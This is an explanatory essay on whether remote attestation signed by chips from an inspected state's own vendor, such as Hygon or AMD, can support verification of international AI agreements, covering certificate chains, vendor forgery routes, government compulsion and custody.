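# Which treaty verification tasks can rely on attestation from the inspected state's own chip vendor

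## How attestation works and who depends on it in an inspection

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report on the software its machine has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what the machine is running. Companies that rent cloud computers from others already use it, because they never see the hardware. Researchers who study how states might verify an agreement on AI have also taken it up, because a signed report could show that a data centre runs only permitted models without inspectors having to read model weights or private conversations.

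Suppose a future agreement with the United States allows a Chinese data centre to run only a listed set of models. American inspectors ask for proof, and the operator sends them a report that lists exactly the permitted software and carries a valid signature. But Hygon, a Chinese company, made the processor that signed the report and issued the certificate that shows the signing key is genuine. The inspectors then have to judge how much the report proves when it relies on a vendor from the inspected state. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem at a data centre in Virginia if they received a report from an AMD processor, with a certificate that AMD issued from California.

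In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) thinks that relying only on vendors from the inspected country would likely be unacceptable in a treaty. A vendor here is the company that designs the chip and certifies its keys. That judgement concerns a state checking its rival. A Chinese company whose model runs in the Virginia data centre worries instead that the American operator will copy the weights, so a report from a chip by Hygon, a Chinese vendor, might be the right one. What goes into the signature explains why it can be more useful to some readers than to others.

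### From a key in the factory to a signed report

The host, whoever physically runs the machine, controls almost everything on it and can make ordinary software report whatever the host wants. Chip designers therefore provide an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the chip, or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on it, that the design shields from the host. Intel's SGX, which appeared in 2015, shields a region inside a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX shield an entire virtual machine, so developers can move ordinary software into it with few changes. Gloria Z explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software on the machine can read. The host still allocates memory and disk space but sees only ciphertext, although it can watch the pattern of accesses.

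Large AI models also need accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own key and attestation. The processor and the accelerator encrypt the traffic between them, and the enclave can bundle the accelerator's report with its own.

Attestation starts in the factory, where the vendor either generates a secret key off the chip and copies it on, or has the chip generate its own key pair, whose secret half never leaves the chip. According to Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a copied key has to stay secret throughout manufacturing, while if the chip makes its own key, an attacker might slip a different public key into the batch that the vendor certifies. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) reports that AMD's scheme starts from a secret that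 AMD issues and fuses into the processor.

When the machine starts, it builds up a record. Read-only code in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on through the bootloader to the kernel of the operating system. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. In the usual construction the chip folds each fingerprint into a register by the rule

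r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

where H is the hash function, h is the fingerprint of the piece about to run, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. Short of a restart, software can only extend the register, never set it to a value of its choosing, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the trace of its own loading. The value that results is the measurement.

A measurement is useful only when compared with a reference value, the number that the agreed software should produce. To get that number, the inspectors need to compile the agreed source code and hash the result, but builds often differ slightly from one computer to the next. The hash also covers only what the designers included in it. According to Gloria Z, Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI design, strongly emphasized that a configuration flag outside the measurement can change how a program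 behaves without changing the hash.

To keep the host from replaying an old report, the inspectors send a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the chip includes it in what it signs. If the signed report contains that number, it was signed after the challenge, but the measurement in it may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine can store a value from boot time until a verifier asks for it, and an attacker who breaks into the kernel after boot could alter programs already measured at launch.

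*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how Intel's SGX signs an attestation report. The application's enclave passes its claims and a newly generated public key to a "quoting enclave", which has access to the device's private key. The quoting enclave signs the report, which then goes back to the challenger. If the challenger is satisfied, it can use the public key in the report to encrypt a secret that only the application's enclave can decrypt. A model owner would send the decryption key for the weights this way, and Gloria Z warns that no weights should load before the check has succeeded. An inspecting state usually has no secret to send, so its last step is to decide whether to accept the claim about the data centre.

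### Who vouches for the chip

The inspectors have never seen this particular chip, so its public key means nothing to them until somebody they believe connects the key to genuine hardware. The usual names for the parties come from the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes internet standards, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an informational document and binds nobody, but much of the field has adopted its vocabulary:

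- The **attester** is the machine that produces the evidence.
- The **verifier** appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy.
- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing data.
- The **endorser** vouches that the attester can measure and sign correctly.

According to the RFC, the endorser is typically a manufacturer. In the cases relevant here, it is the chip vendor. *AMD Key Distribution Service*, an IETF wiki page, classifies the AMD server that distributes chip certificates as an "endorsement distribution endpoint".

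Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements*, a draft update to the RFC, explain why attestation needs an endorser. Each layer of software is measured by the layer beneath it, but nothing on the machine can verify the lowest layer, the read-only code and circuitry that take the first measurement. A statement from outside the machine has to cover that layer, which forms the root of trust together with its signing key. A verifier trusts an endorser by storing the endorser's root certificate, and from then on it accepts any chip that the certificate covers.

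Anyone with a laptop can repeat the other checks, but an inspector can only decide whether to believe the endorsement. Whoever controls the vendor's keys could in principle certify a key that isn't in any chip. Thaler and colleagues also say that the verifier must decide for itself which endorser to believe about which component. If it took the endorser's name from the evidence, the attester would be choosing who vouches for it. This rule matters more between states than between companies. An inspecting state would break it by accepting whatever root certificate came with the other side's machines.

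It also matters who runs the verifier. In the RFC, "verifier" means only the role of appraising evidence, which software can fill, though papers on AI agreements often call the inspecting state "the Verifier". Under Intel's original scheme, a challenger sent the signature to Intel's attestation service to be checked. A later scheme, DCAP, lets others run the checking infrastructure. An inspecting state could then check signatures on its own computers, but the certificates would still chain back to Intel.

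The relying party changes from one use to another even when the endorser stays the same:

| Situation | Host | Endorser | Relying party | Whose cheating it fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US inspects a Chinese data centre with Hygon chips | Chinese | Hygon | United States | China's |
| China inspects an American data centre with AMD chips | American | AMD | China | The United States' |
| A Chinese model runs on Hygon chips in an American data centre | American | Hygon | Chinese model owner | The American host's |
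| An American model runs on AMD chips in a Chinese data centre | Chinese | AMD | American model owner | The Chinese host's |

The RFC lists model protection among its use cases. Its example is a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside a device and wants to keep the model secret, possibly even from the device's buyer. The service that holds the model is the relying party, and it releases the model or its decryption key only after the device passes attestation.

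### American and Chinese roots

Neither state has to use the other's chips to produce attestation reports. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each run a certificate authority in the United States, and at least two Chinese companies, Hygon and Huawei, run their own.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives the American example in full. The chain runs

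AMD Root Key → AMD SEV Key → Versioned Chip Endorsement Key → report

The top two keys in the chain are 4096-bit RSA keys specific to a product line. The third is an elliptic-curve key specific to one chip running one set of firmware versions, so a firmware update brings a new key and certificate. The root certificate lists Advanced Micro Devices of Santa Clara, US, as both subject and issuer, so the chain ends with AMD vouching for itself. AMD also generates each chip certificate on request and publishes a list of those it has revoked, so a user depends on the company's current conduct as well as on what it did in the factory.

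The Chinese counterpart looks strikingly similar. Hygon publishes code for checking reports from its DCU accelerators, and the chain in that code runs

Hygon Root Key → Hygon Signing Key → Chip Endorsement Key → report

The program first compares the challenge value in the report with the one the checker sent and rejects the report if they differ. It then verifies the root key's signature on itself and works down link by link. Hygon's processors have their own enclave technology, CSV, short for China Security Virtualization. Its reports carry a nonce, a digest of the virtual machine at launch and the policy under which it runs, as the source code in docs.rs' *csv-rs 0.1.0* sets out. The CSV chain has an extra link, because the chip's key certifies a platform key and the platform key signs the report. The machine's owner can sign the platform key too. (Alibaba Cloud, in a simpler account of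 CSV, has the chip key sign the report directly.)

Hygon's signatures use the Chinese algorithms SM2 and SM3. An American inspector should still be able to check them, since the algorithms are public and Hygon's checking code runs on OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library. The problem is that the root certificate at the top of the chain comes built into the code, and *Module certs* on docs.rs gives its origin as Hygon's own certificate site.

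In Huawei Cloud's QingTian enclaves, the attestation comes from the QingTian hypervisor, the software layer that creates and manages the virtual machines. Huawei Cloud's *Attestation Document* describes a signed file with a timestamp, a set of measurement registers and the certificate chain. The nonce is optional, and an inspector who left it out would have only the hypervisor's own timestamp as evidence of freshness. According to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification*, the root certificate carries the country code CN and the name Huawei Technologies. So the company that runs the cloud also holds the root used to verify its attestations. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves work in much the same way on the American side. When an AMD processor runs in another company's cloud, the host and the endorser are at least separate firms.

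Attestation's dependence on the processor vendor is also a problem for companies that want independent checks, according to a post by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body (CNCF, 2025). The post describes a scheme, already in production on Hygon CSV, that adds a separate security module with its own certificate authority.

A server can also have more than one endorser. Thaler and colleagues allow for the hardware, firmware and operating system to come from different vendors, each vouching for its own part. A machine that paired a Hygon processor with an NVIDIA accelerator would have a Chinese endorser for one chip and an American one for the other, so inspectors would have to check separately for each chip whether the vendor is from the inspected state.

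### Authentication and certification

A version of this problem arose in nuclear arms control long before it did in AI. Inspectors need a measuring instrument to confirm that an object is a warhead, and both sides have reason to distrust it. Brotz's paper *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, separates the two sides' suspicions.

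**Authentication** gives the inspecting state confidence that the equipment's data is correct and complete, and that nobody has altered the equipment to give a false impression of compliance. **Certification** gives the inspected state confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the scope of the agreement. Both are meant to ensure that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing more, but a failure of authentication can deceive the inspecting state, while a failure of certification can expose the inspected state's secrets.

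The word "host" has different meanings in nuclear verification and computing. In Brotz's paper, the host is the inspected party and the "monitor" is the inspecting party. In computing, the host is whoever operates the machine. These are often the same party, since an inspected state usually runs its own data centres. But when American evaluators test a Chinese model on American machines, China is the host in the nuclear sense and the United States is the host in the computing sense. It is safer to say "inspected state" for the nuclear sense and keep "host" for the computing sense.

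Brotz strictly defines the provider of equipment as whoever last had sole control of it. An off-the-shelf instrument that the inspected state bought and set up before the inspectors arrived therefore counts as the inspected state's equipment, whoever made it. An NVIDIA accelerator that has stood in a Chinese data centre for two years is Chinese-provided, even though its keys chain to an American root. Likewise, a Hygon processor in an American data centre would be American-provided. An inspector therefore needs to know both who has had custody of a chip and who its vendor is.

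Brotz also distinguishes an exact comparison, in which an inspector checks equipment against a trusted copy bit by bit or by hash, from a functional comparison, which is used to determine whether a design meets its requirements. Attestation automates the exact comparison, but somebody still has to read the source code and decide whether it does what the treaty allows. In an attestation, the chip under inspection takes the hash, whereas Brotz has the inspector make the comparison. The inspecting state therefore has to authenticate the chip before it can use the chip's report to authenticate anything else.

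The Hygon report does little to solve the authentication problem for the American inspectors in the Chinese data centre, because the party vouching for the measuring hardware belongs to the state whose honesty is in doubt. The Hygon chip does help China with certification. China can question the company's engineers and examine its designs, which it could hardly do with an American chip, though a friendly vendor can still ship a processor with exploitable flaws. The positions are reversed in Virginia, where AMD's report helps the United States with certification but does little to solve the authentication problem for Chinese inspectors. Cloud customers seldom have to consider this, because the customer and the cloud company can usually both accept a chip vendor with no stake in a dispute between them. Two rival states with their own chip industries may not find such a vendor.

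## What a chip vendor can falsify, and what its government can make it do

American inspectors who have to rely on a report from a Hygon chip need to know what Hygon could fake, and Chinese inspectors in Virginia need to know the same about AMD. A vendor has at least five ways to cheat. Some make attestation reports false, and some expose the data inside an enclave. Some would be much easier to catch than others.

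| What the vendor does | Are reports still true? | Is data still secret? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies a key that sits in no genuine chip | No | Not if the owner sends it to the fake enclave | A surplus certificate |
| Uses its copy of a real chip's key | No | Not if the owner sends it to the fake enclave | Almost none |
| Signs firmware that reports a false measurement | No | No, if the firmware also leaks memory | A signed file on the machine |
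| Builds a hidden function into the chip | Depends on the function | Depends on the function | Permanent, but buried in the circuitry |
| Stays silent about a known flaw | Depends on the flaw | Depends on the flaw | None outside the company |

### Invented keys and copied keys

The easiest way to falsify a report requires no chip. Hygon could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify the public key and give the private key to the data centre's operator. The operator would then write a report that lists only permitted models, add the inspectors' nonce and sign it. The report would pass every check, whatever the real chips were doing. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key or can certify a new one could in principle produce valid reports for any software.

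*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, considers a manufacturer that does this together with a spy agency. Nothing in the protocol would stop them from adding a fake enclave to a network, but they could not necessarily decrypt an enclave that was already running. That limit gives a model owner little protection, because the public key in a fake report belongs to the attacker, who can read whatever the owner encrypts with it.

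Inspectors can sometimes detect an invented key because AMD's chip certificates contain a hardware identifier. If they have a list of the processors in the building, they could notice an identifier that isn't on it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) makes this a formal check. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the vendor's evidence, which adds a few milliseconds. But the check was designed to catch an outsider who passes off their own machine as one of the organisation's, and it relies on the vendor to link each key to the right chip. A dishonest vendor could certify its invented key under the identifier of a chip on the list. Inspectors could then look for two different keys certified for one chip running the same firmware, but they might have no record of issued certificates to search,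 because AMD does not store chip certificates in its key distribution system and gives every one the serial number zero.

If the vendor kept a copy of the chip's real key, there is no second key to find. Intel's practice is the best documented. Each processor with SGX has a root provisioning key, which supports attestation, and a root sealing key, which protects data that an enclave stores outside itself. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, which draws on older Intel documents, Intel generates a provisioning key for each processor, burns it into the chip and keeps a copy in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, in a protected data centre. It does not keep the sealing key. In a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says it removes all traces of the sealing key from its systems after burning it in.

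So at least one vendor keeps the attestation secret and, by its own account, deletes the storage secret. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, Intel knows each provisioning key so that it can support attestation, and users trust the company to use its signing keys only in the documented ways. Users can do little to check this, and heise online notes that Intel no longer documents the provisioning key.

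The same division applies to servers with several processors, although their shared keys don't exist until someone assembles the machine. The processors generate a platform key, encrypt it and send it to Intel's registration service. The service derives a public key from the platform key and certifies it. Intel says the platform key alone cannot unseal an enclave's stored data, because the sealing keys also depend on another value unique to that machine.

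If a Chinese company has weights on an Intel server in Virginia, this division protects files that the enclave has already sealed, but a forged report could still divert the next delivery of weights. The division doesn't help Chinese inspectors who only want to know what the server is running, because Intel keeps the secret that makes reports believable.

AMD probably has the same power. Sakurai writes that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from, and AMD's specification supports this. Customers can fetch certificates for firmware versions that AMD hasn't released yet. On AMD's Milan processors, three of the version numbers in a certificate can each take 128 values and a fourth can take 256, so a single chip has about 537 million possible combinations. AMD is unlikely to have recorded that many public keys for every chip at the factory, so it presumably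 computes them from a secret it still holds.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a second kind of key, which belongs to a cloud provider instead of a chip. The key comes from a 256-bit seed unique to each provider and product line. According to Sakurai, AMD's key service manages this seed. The certificate carries the provider's identifier but no chip identifier, so inspectors who accept it can't match it to a processor on their list.

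NVIDIA says that it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell accelerator during manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host. That promise covers only exposure on the machine running the chip, so NVIDIA could honor it and still hold a copy of the key. The checking code published by Hygon, a Chinese vendor, can confirm that a signature is valid, but no such code can detect whether anyone else has the key.

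*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind today's enclaves, including that the manufacturer knows neither the root of trust nor the attestation keys. Intel's arrangement violates that assumption. As a remedy, Bellemare suggests a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny random differences between chips. The manufacturer can't predict or control those differences, and the chip doesn't need to store the key because it regenerates the key each time it powers up.

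This would work well against a vendor that builds the agreed circuit but wants to learn the key, and much less well against one willing to build a different circuit. Someone also has to certify the circuit's public key, and if the vendor does this, it can still certify one it made up.

### Firmware, hidden circuits and silence

The vendor also writes and signs the lowest layers of software, including the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor. If that firmware reports a false measurement, a genuine chip will sign it with its genuine key. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI models confidentially, accepts that users have to trust the vendor for these layers, which are closed-source and which nobody else can rebuild. As reassurance, it says that the signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so a machine can't claim a newer version than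 it has, and that every user gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

Both points hold against a dishonest operator, but a vendor can get around them. AMD's certificates identify firmware by version numbers and contain no hash of it. A vendor could sign a special build for one data centre and give it the same version numbers as the public release. This would be riskier than using a copied key, because inspectors who obtained the file could compare it with the firmware used elsewhere, and the vendor would struggle to explain why it had signed a different build.

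Finding out what the firmware does is harder. The kernel module is the only open-source component of NVIDIA's confidential-computing system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports experiments on that module but could offer only reasoned speculation about some of the other components.

A hidden function in the silicon can do anything the designer can fit on the chip, such as leaking memory keys or signing a false measurement after a secret trigger. Bellemare quotes earlier work that describes two ways to insert one. The designer of a component can add an undeclared function, or the manufacturer can alter the design during fabrication. One malicious employee may be enough. For the many vendors that don't make their own chips, the second route also involves another company, and possibly another country.

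The vendor's easiest option is to stay silent about a flaw. Hygon, for example, could find a flaw that lets a machine's operator forge reports, and tell only its government. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives ÆPIC Leak as an example of a flaw this serious. A microcode mistake left part of a private register uncleared, which let an attacker using only software extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations. If outsiders discover a concealed flaw years later, the vendor can claim that it didn't know, and only its internal records could prove otherwise.

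### Why inspecting finished chips does not settle the matter

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives two reasons why an inspecting state can't rely on laboratory examination to find hidden functions in the other side's advanced chips. First, there is no known non-destructive way to image tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. A laboratory might be able to image the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and repeat, but this would destroy the chip, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether it is feasible. Second, there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip doesn't show that other chips are clean.

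Random sampling can still help if the cheating requires many altered chips. If m of the N chips in a data centre are altered and the inspectors destroy a random sample of n, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is roughly

P(miss) ≈ (1 − m/N)^n

A sample of 50 chips from a batch of 10,000 would miss every altered chip about 0.5 percent of the time if 1,000 were altered, and 99.5 percent of the time if only one were. These figures assume that the laboratory can recognise an altered chip, which would require a trustworthy copy of the design.

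The number of chips a cheat must alter depends on the goal. A state that wants to hide a large training run probably has to alter many chips. Stealing a model's weights may take only one altered chip in a group of accelerators that share unencrypted data, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against that kind of threat by inspecting finished chips. Inspecting a sample of chips is therefore more useful to an inspecting state than to a model owner.

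Single-layer chips with much larger features can be imaged reliably, which makes them easier to check, but they would be far slower. The two states could also watch each other's chips being designed and made, but Harack and colleagues expect firms and governments to resist this strongly because it could reveal the trade secrets that keep leading chip designers and factories ahead.

Even a perfect microscope could find a hidden circuit but couldn't show whether the vendor has a copy of the key, will later certify an invented key, or knows of a flaw it hasn't disclosed.

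### What governments can require

Critics of Chinese vendors most often cite the *2017 PRC National Intelligence Law*. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. The article does not mention chips, keys or false certificates, but its wording is broad enough to cover a request for any of them. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding new principles. If so, Chinese agencies expected cooperation before the law was passed.

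American law also allows the government to compel secret help. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a court that sits in secret can order companies and individuals to give a surveillance operation the technical help it needs and to keep the operation secret. The court must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be easy to show for a Chinese government inspector, whereas Article 7 mentions no court. The American provision concerns surveillance, so it fits an order to expose an enclave's data better than an order to deceive inspectors about what a data centre is running.

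The American government has also tried to make a vendor sign altered software. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by producing a special version of its operating system. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after the FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. A similar dispute over intelligence work might not become public.

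A government can also change what a chip vendor does at short notice. On August 26, 2022, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 accelerators to China. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on August 31. This episode is weaker evidence that a government could make a vendor lie, because a restriction on sales soon becomes public and involves no deception.

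China has a more specific rule on flaws, which requires vendors to share vulnerability reports with the industry ministry within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). The industry ministry, cyberspace regulator and public security ministry jointly issued the rule on July 12, 2021, and it took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two-day deadline.

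If Hygon found a flaw that allowed forged reports, Chinese officials could therefore know about it well before American inspectors did. When a Chinese model runs on Hygon chips in Virginia, the same rule could help the model's owner, because the officials who learn of flaws first are on the owner's side.

The United States handles flaws differently, but its agencies can also keep them secret. Under a process whose charter the White House published in 2017, they decide whether to disclose a flaw they discover or keep it secret for use in their own operations. Chinese inspectors therefore couldn't assume that the US government would warn them about a weakness in AMD's chips.

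Evidence that governments have used vendors in this way is much thinner than the list of legal powers. B2B Cyber Security's *China Unternehmen muessen Schwachstellen melden Hacker warten bereits* summarises a report in which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suspects that China's state-controlled hackers get previously unknown flaws from the ministry's database. Reuters reported in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had paid the American security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The CIA also secretly co-owned a supposedly neutral Swiss maker of cipher machines for decades.

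There is no public case of Hygon, Huawei, Intel, AMD or NVIDIA forging an attestation for its government. This should count as only weak evidence that they wouldn't do so under a treaty, because a report signed with a copied key would look the same as a genuine one. Attestation has also so far protected commercial data, which gives a state less reason to cheat than a treaty on advanced AI would.

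### Would a vendor risk its reputation?

A vendor has good commercial reasons to refuse to forge reports. AMD and Intel sell processors to banks, cloud companies and foreign governments, and either could lose customers worldwide if it were proven to have forged one. *Double Blind Evals* relies on this kind of reasoning when it claims that users can be very confident in an enclave if they believe the cloud provider and the manufacturer have too little incentive to collude against them.

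The argument is most convincing for firmware and circuits that every customer shares, because a back door there would put the vendor's largest customers at risk and an independent researcher might find it. Fear of exposure is the weakest deterrent against forging a report with a copied key, which is also the easiest kind of forgery. Such a report deceives only the state that receives it, exposes no customer's data, and leaves nothing on the chip to find.

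A government can also punish a vendor for refusing. The vendor has to weigh the chance of exposure, multiplied by the business it would lose, against what its state could do to it. Secrecy laws make exposure less likely, and a vendor that sells mainly at home has less foreign business to lose. Gloria Z thinks collusion may not be far-fetched when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. Exposure doesn't always ruin a vendor. After the Reuters report, several speakers pulled out of RSA's 2014 conference, but the company stayed in business.

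The vendor's reputation gives its executives a reason to refuse a request from their government, but it does little to stop an employee with access to the signing keys or an intelligence agency that steals them.

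## How to decide whose vendor a verification task needs

Beijing has ways to press Hygon for a false report, and Washington has ways to press AMD. Whether this rules a vendor out depends on the task, because the state that could obtain a forgery doesn't always have a use for one. Five questions, asked in order, settle whether a report can bear the weight that someone wants to put on it:

1. What exactly is the report supposed to show?
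2. Who relies on it?
3. Who gains if it is false?
4. Can the party that gains direct the vendor?
5. Who has had the machine to themselves?

### From the claim to the vendor

The claim has to be something a chip can report, such as "This server started with the agreed software." A chip can report "This server is running the permitted version of the model" only if the designers include the model itself in what the chip measures, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments do this today. No chip, whoever made it, can report that nothing else in the building is running a forbidden model.

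A loosely worded claim often combines two verification tasks. Suppose American inspectors bring testing software to a Chinese data centre. The United States needs to know that the software ran unaltered, and China would gain if it hadn't. China needs to know that the software sent out only the agreed result, and the United States would gain from a false assurance that it did. The test therefore has to be applied to each task separately, and the answers may point to different vendors. In a treaty that limits both countries, each side is inspector and inspected in turn, as Brotz observes of nuclear agreements, so the same two tasks arise again with the roles reversed.

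The party that gains from a false report is usually a state, but it can also be a company hiding something from its own government. Identifying that party exactly matters because the next step is to work out what it can make the vendor do. A party "directs" a vendor when it gets the vendor to cooperate in a deception, whether through law, ownership, pressure or a secret arrangement. Stealing the vendor's keys doesn't count, because theft is a failure of the vendor's security and an adversary anywhere might manage it.

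A root of trust serves a task only if the party it must restrain cannot direct the vendor. American inspectors at the Chinese data centre need to restrain China, which can direct Hygon, so a Hygon root fails. If the same data centre ran on AMD processors, the root would pass, because China cannot direct AMD. For Chinese inspectors in Virginia, AMD would fail and Hygon would pass. A Chinese company that sends its model to Virginia needs to restrain the American host, so Hygon passes there too. AMD would likewise pass for an American model in China.

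Birkholz and colleagues compare one way of presenting attestation results to a traveller showing a passport, which immigration officials accept because they trust the authority that issued it. A traveller's own government is normally a good authority on who the traveller is, because it gains nothing by lying. But it may give an intelligence officer an authentic passport in a false name, and examining that passport more closely won't reveal the officer's real identity.

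The inspected state does not have to trust the vendor. American inspectors could learn a good deal from an AMD attestation report even if China deeply distrusted AMD. China may well keep AMD chips away from its secrets because the chips might leak them to the United States, but that risk is separate from what inspectors can learn from the report.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assign components in this way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, their design for a gateway that records a data centre's traffic. Their diagrams colour each part according to which side relies on it. The inspecting side supplies the processor that hashes the traffic, since the inspected state would gain from a false hash. That processor could smuggle secrets to the inspectors by varying the timing of its signals, so the inspected state controls a second device that evens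 out the timing of the hashes. Each side watches the other's device through a passive optical splitter, and no processor has to be trusted by both sides.

A vendor must satisfy the rule to be trusted, but satisfying it isn't enough. A vendor beyond the cheating party's reach may still make a weak chip or have its own reasons to deceive. A vendor in a third country would satisfy the rule for both rivals if neither could direct it, but the Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA secretly co-owned also appeared to be independent.

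### Custody is a separate question

A suitable vendor doesn't make up for an adversary having had months of unsupervised access to the machine. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device allows a number of attacks. A verifier may therefore accept a device on its own premises but refuse an identical one elsewhere.

Under Brotz's definition, equipment counts as provided by whoever last had sole control of it. A Hygon server that a Chinese company seals in Shanghai and ships to Virginia would become American-provided after one unobserved night in the American loading bay, even though the chip's certificate would look the same.

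The nuclear laboratories worked out procedures for equipment that inspectors leave in storage between visits. In *Authentication Procedures*, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) write that inspectors need some way to confirm that the equipment stayed protected, and must authenticate it again to some degree if it didn't. They recommend combining seals with video surveillance, because a cheat then has to defeat both at the same time, using a different method for each.

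*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats untrusted supply chains and untrusted operating environments as separate challenges. It proposes disclosing and checking chip designs to address the first, and physically monitoring the places where the chips run to address the second. It concludes that heavy precautions matter most when the hardware comes from untrusted suppliers and the inspected state also operates it.

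The grid below shows the four combinations of vendor and custody. A vendor is a rival if the party with something to gain can direct it, and friendly otherwise. Every entry stays true if the two countries and their vendors swap places.

| | The relying party's side has custody | The rival has custody |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly vendor** | American inspectors analyse records on their own AMD server in Maryland. They hardly need a report. | A Chinese model runs on Hygon chips in Virginia. The report is useful, and physical attack is the main danger. |
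| **Rival vendor** | Chinese inspectors analyse records on an AMD server that they bought and keep in Beijing. A hidden function is the main danger. | American inspectors read a Hygon report from a Chinese data centre. A valid report proves little. |

The Beijing case is better than it looks because the inspectors can load the software themselves, so AMD's ability to forge reports hardly matters to them. They can also keep the server off any network. A hidden circuit would then have few ways to receive a trigger or send anything out, though it might still corrupt a result. More generally, Baker and colleagues say that inspectors who operate the hardware have extra defences against such triggers. Kouzes and colleagues suggest buying widely sold commercial software "blind", so that nobody can tamper with the copy meant for inspectors. Inspectors could buy a server the same way, although this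 would not protect them from a function that the vendor builds into every chip.

An inspected state has good reasons to push for the combination from which inspectors learn least. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a Sandia presentation in Beijing, Marleau (2015) expected that a country showing its warheads would want to own and thoroughly vet any digital computer near them. A country showing its AI models would probably want the same. But when the inspected side provides the equipment, the inspectors have to authenticate it, and Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, expect processors to be the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can't avoid the rule by examining the chips, either. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available checks on how chips are made and found that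 no single one gives enough protection.

Inspectors can sometimes learn from equipment the other side owns if they make a choice the owner can't predict. Marleau discusses a scheme in which the inspected state loads neutron detectors with the inverse of a warhead's image, so that a matching warhead produces a blank picture. A blank picture means little by itself, because the inspected state controls the detectors, the loading and the result. The state therefore presents several loaded detectors and several warheads, and the inspectors choose how to pair them, so any mismatch is likely to show over many rounds. An attestation nonce is also unpredictable, but it gives inspectors much less protection, because anyone with a copy of the chip's key can sign whatever nonce the inspectors send.

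### What a valid report is worth

A small calculation shows how much the choice of vendor matters. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual country or chip.

Suppose that, before any report arrives, the inspectors put the chance of a violation at 20 percent. A compliant state produces a valid report 99 percent of the time, with the remaining 1 percent lost to honest faults such as outdated firmware. A violating state can get a valid report in two ways. With probability c the vendor cooperates and the forgery succeeds. Otherwise the state must forge the report without the vendor, which works with probability f. The chance that a violating state produces a valid report is therefore

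q = c + (1 − c)f

and by Bayes' rule the chance of a violation after a valid report is

P(violation | valid report) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8 × 0.99)

| Situation | c | f | q | Chance of violation after a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspected state can direct the vendor | 0.9 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 18.6% |
| It cannot, and the chip resists attack well | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.75% | 2.4% |
| It cannot, but it can attack the chip fairly well | 0.05 | 0.3 | 33.5% | 7.8% |

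If the inspected state can direct the vendor, a valid report barely changes the inspectors' initial 20 percent estimate of the chance of a violation, because a violator would produce such a report 90.5 percent of the time and a compliant state 99 percent of the time. Better engineering can't fix this. Even if nobody could forge a report without the vendor (f = 0), the chance of a violation after a valid report would still be 18.5 percent.

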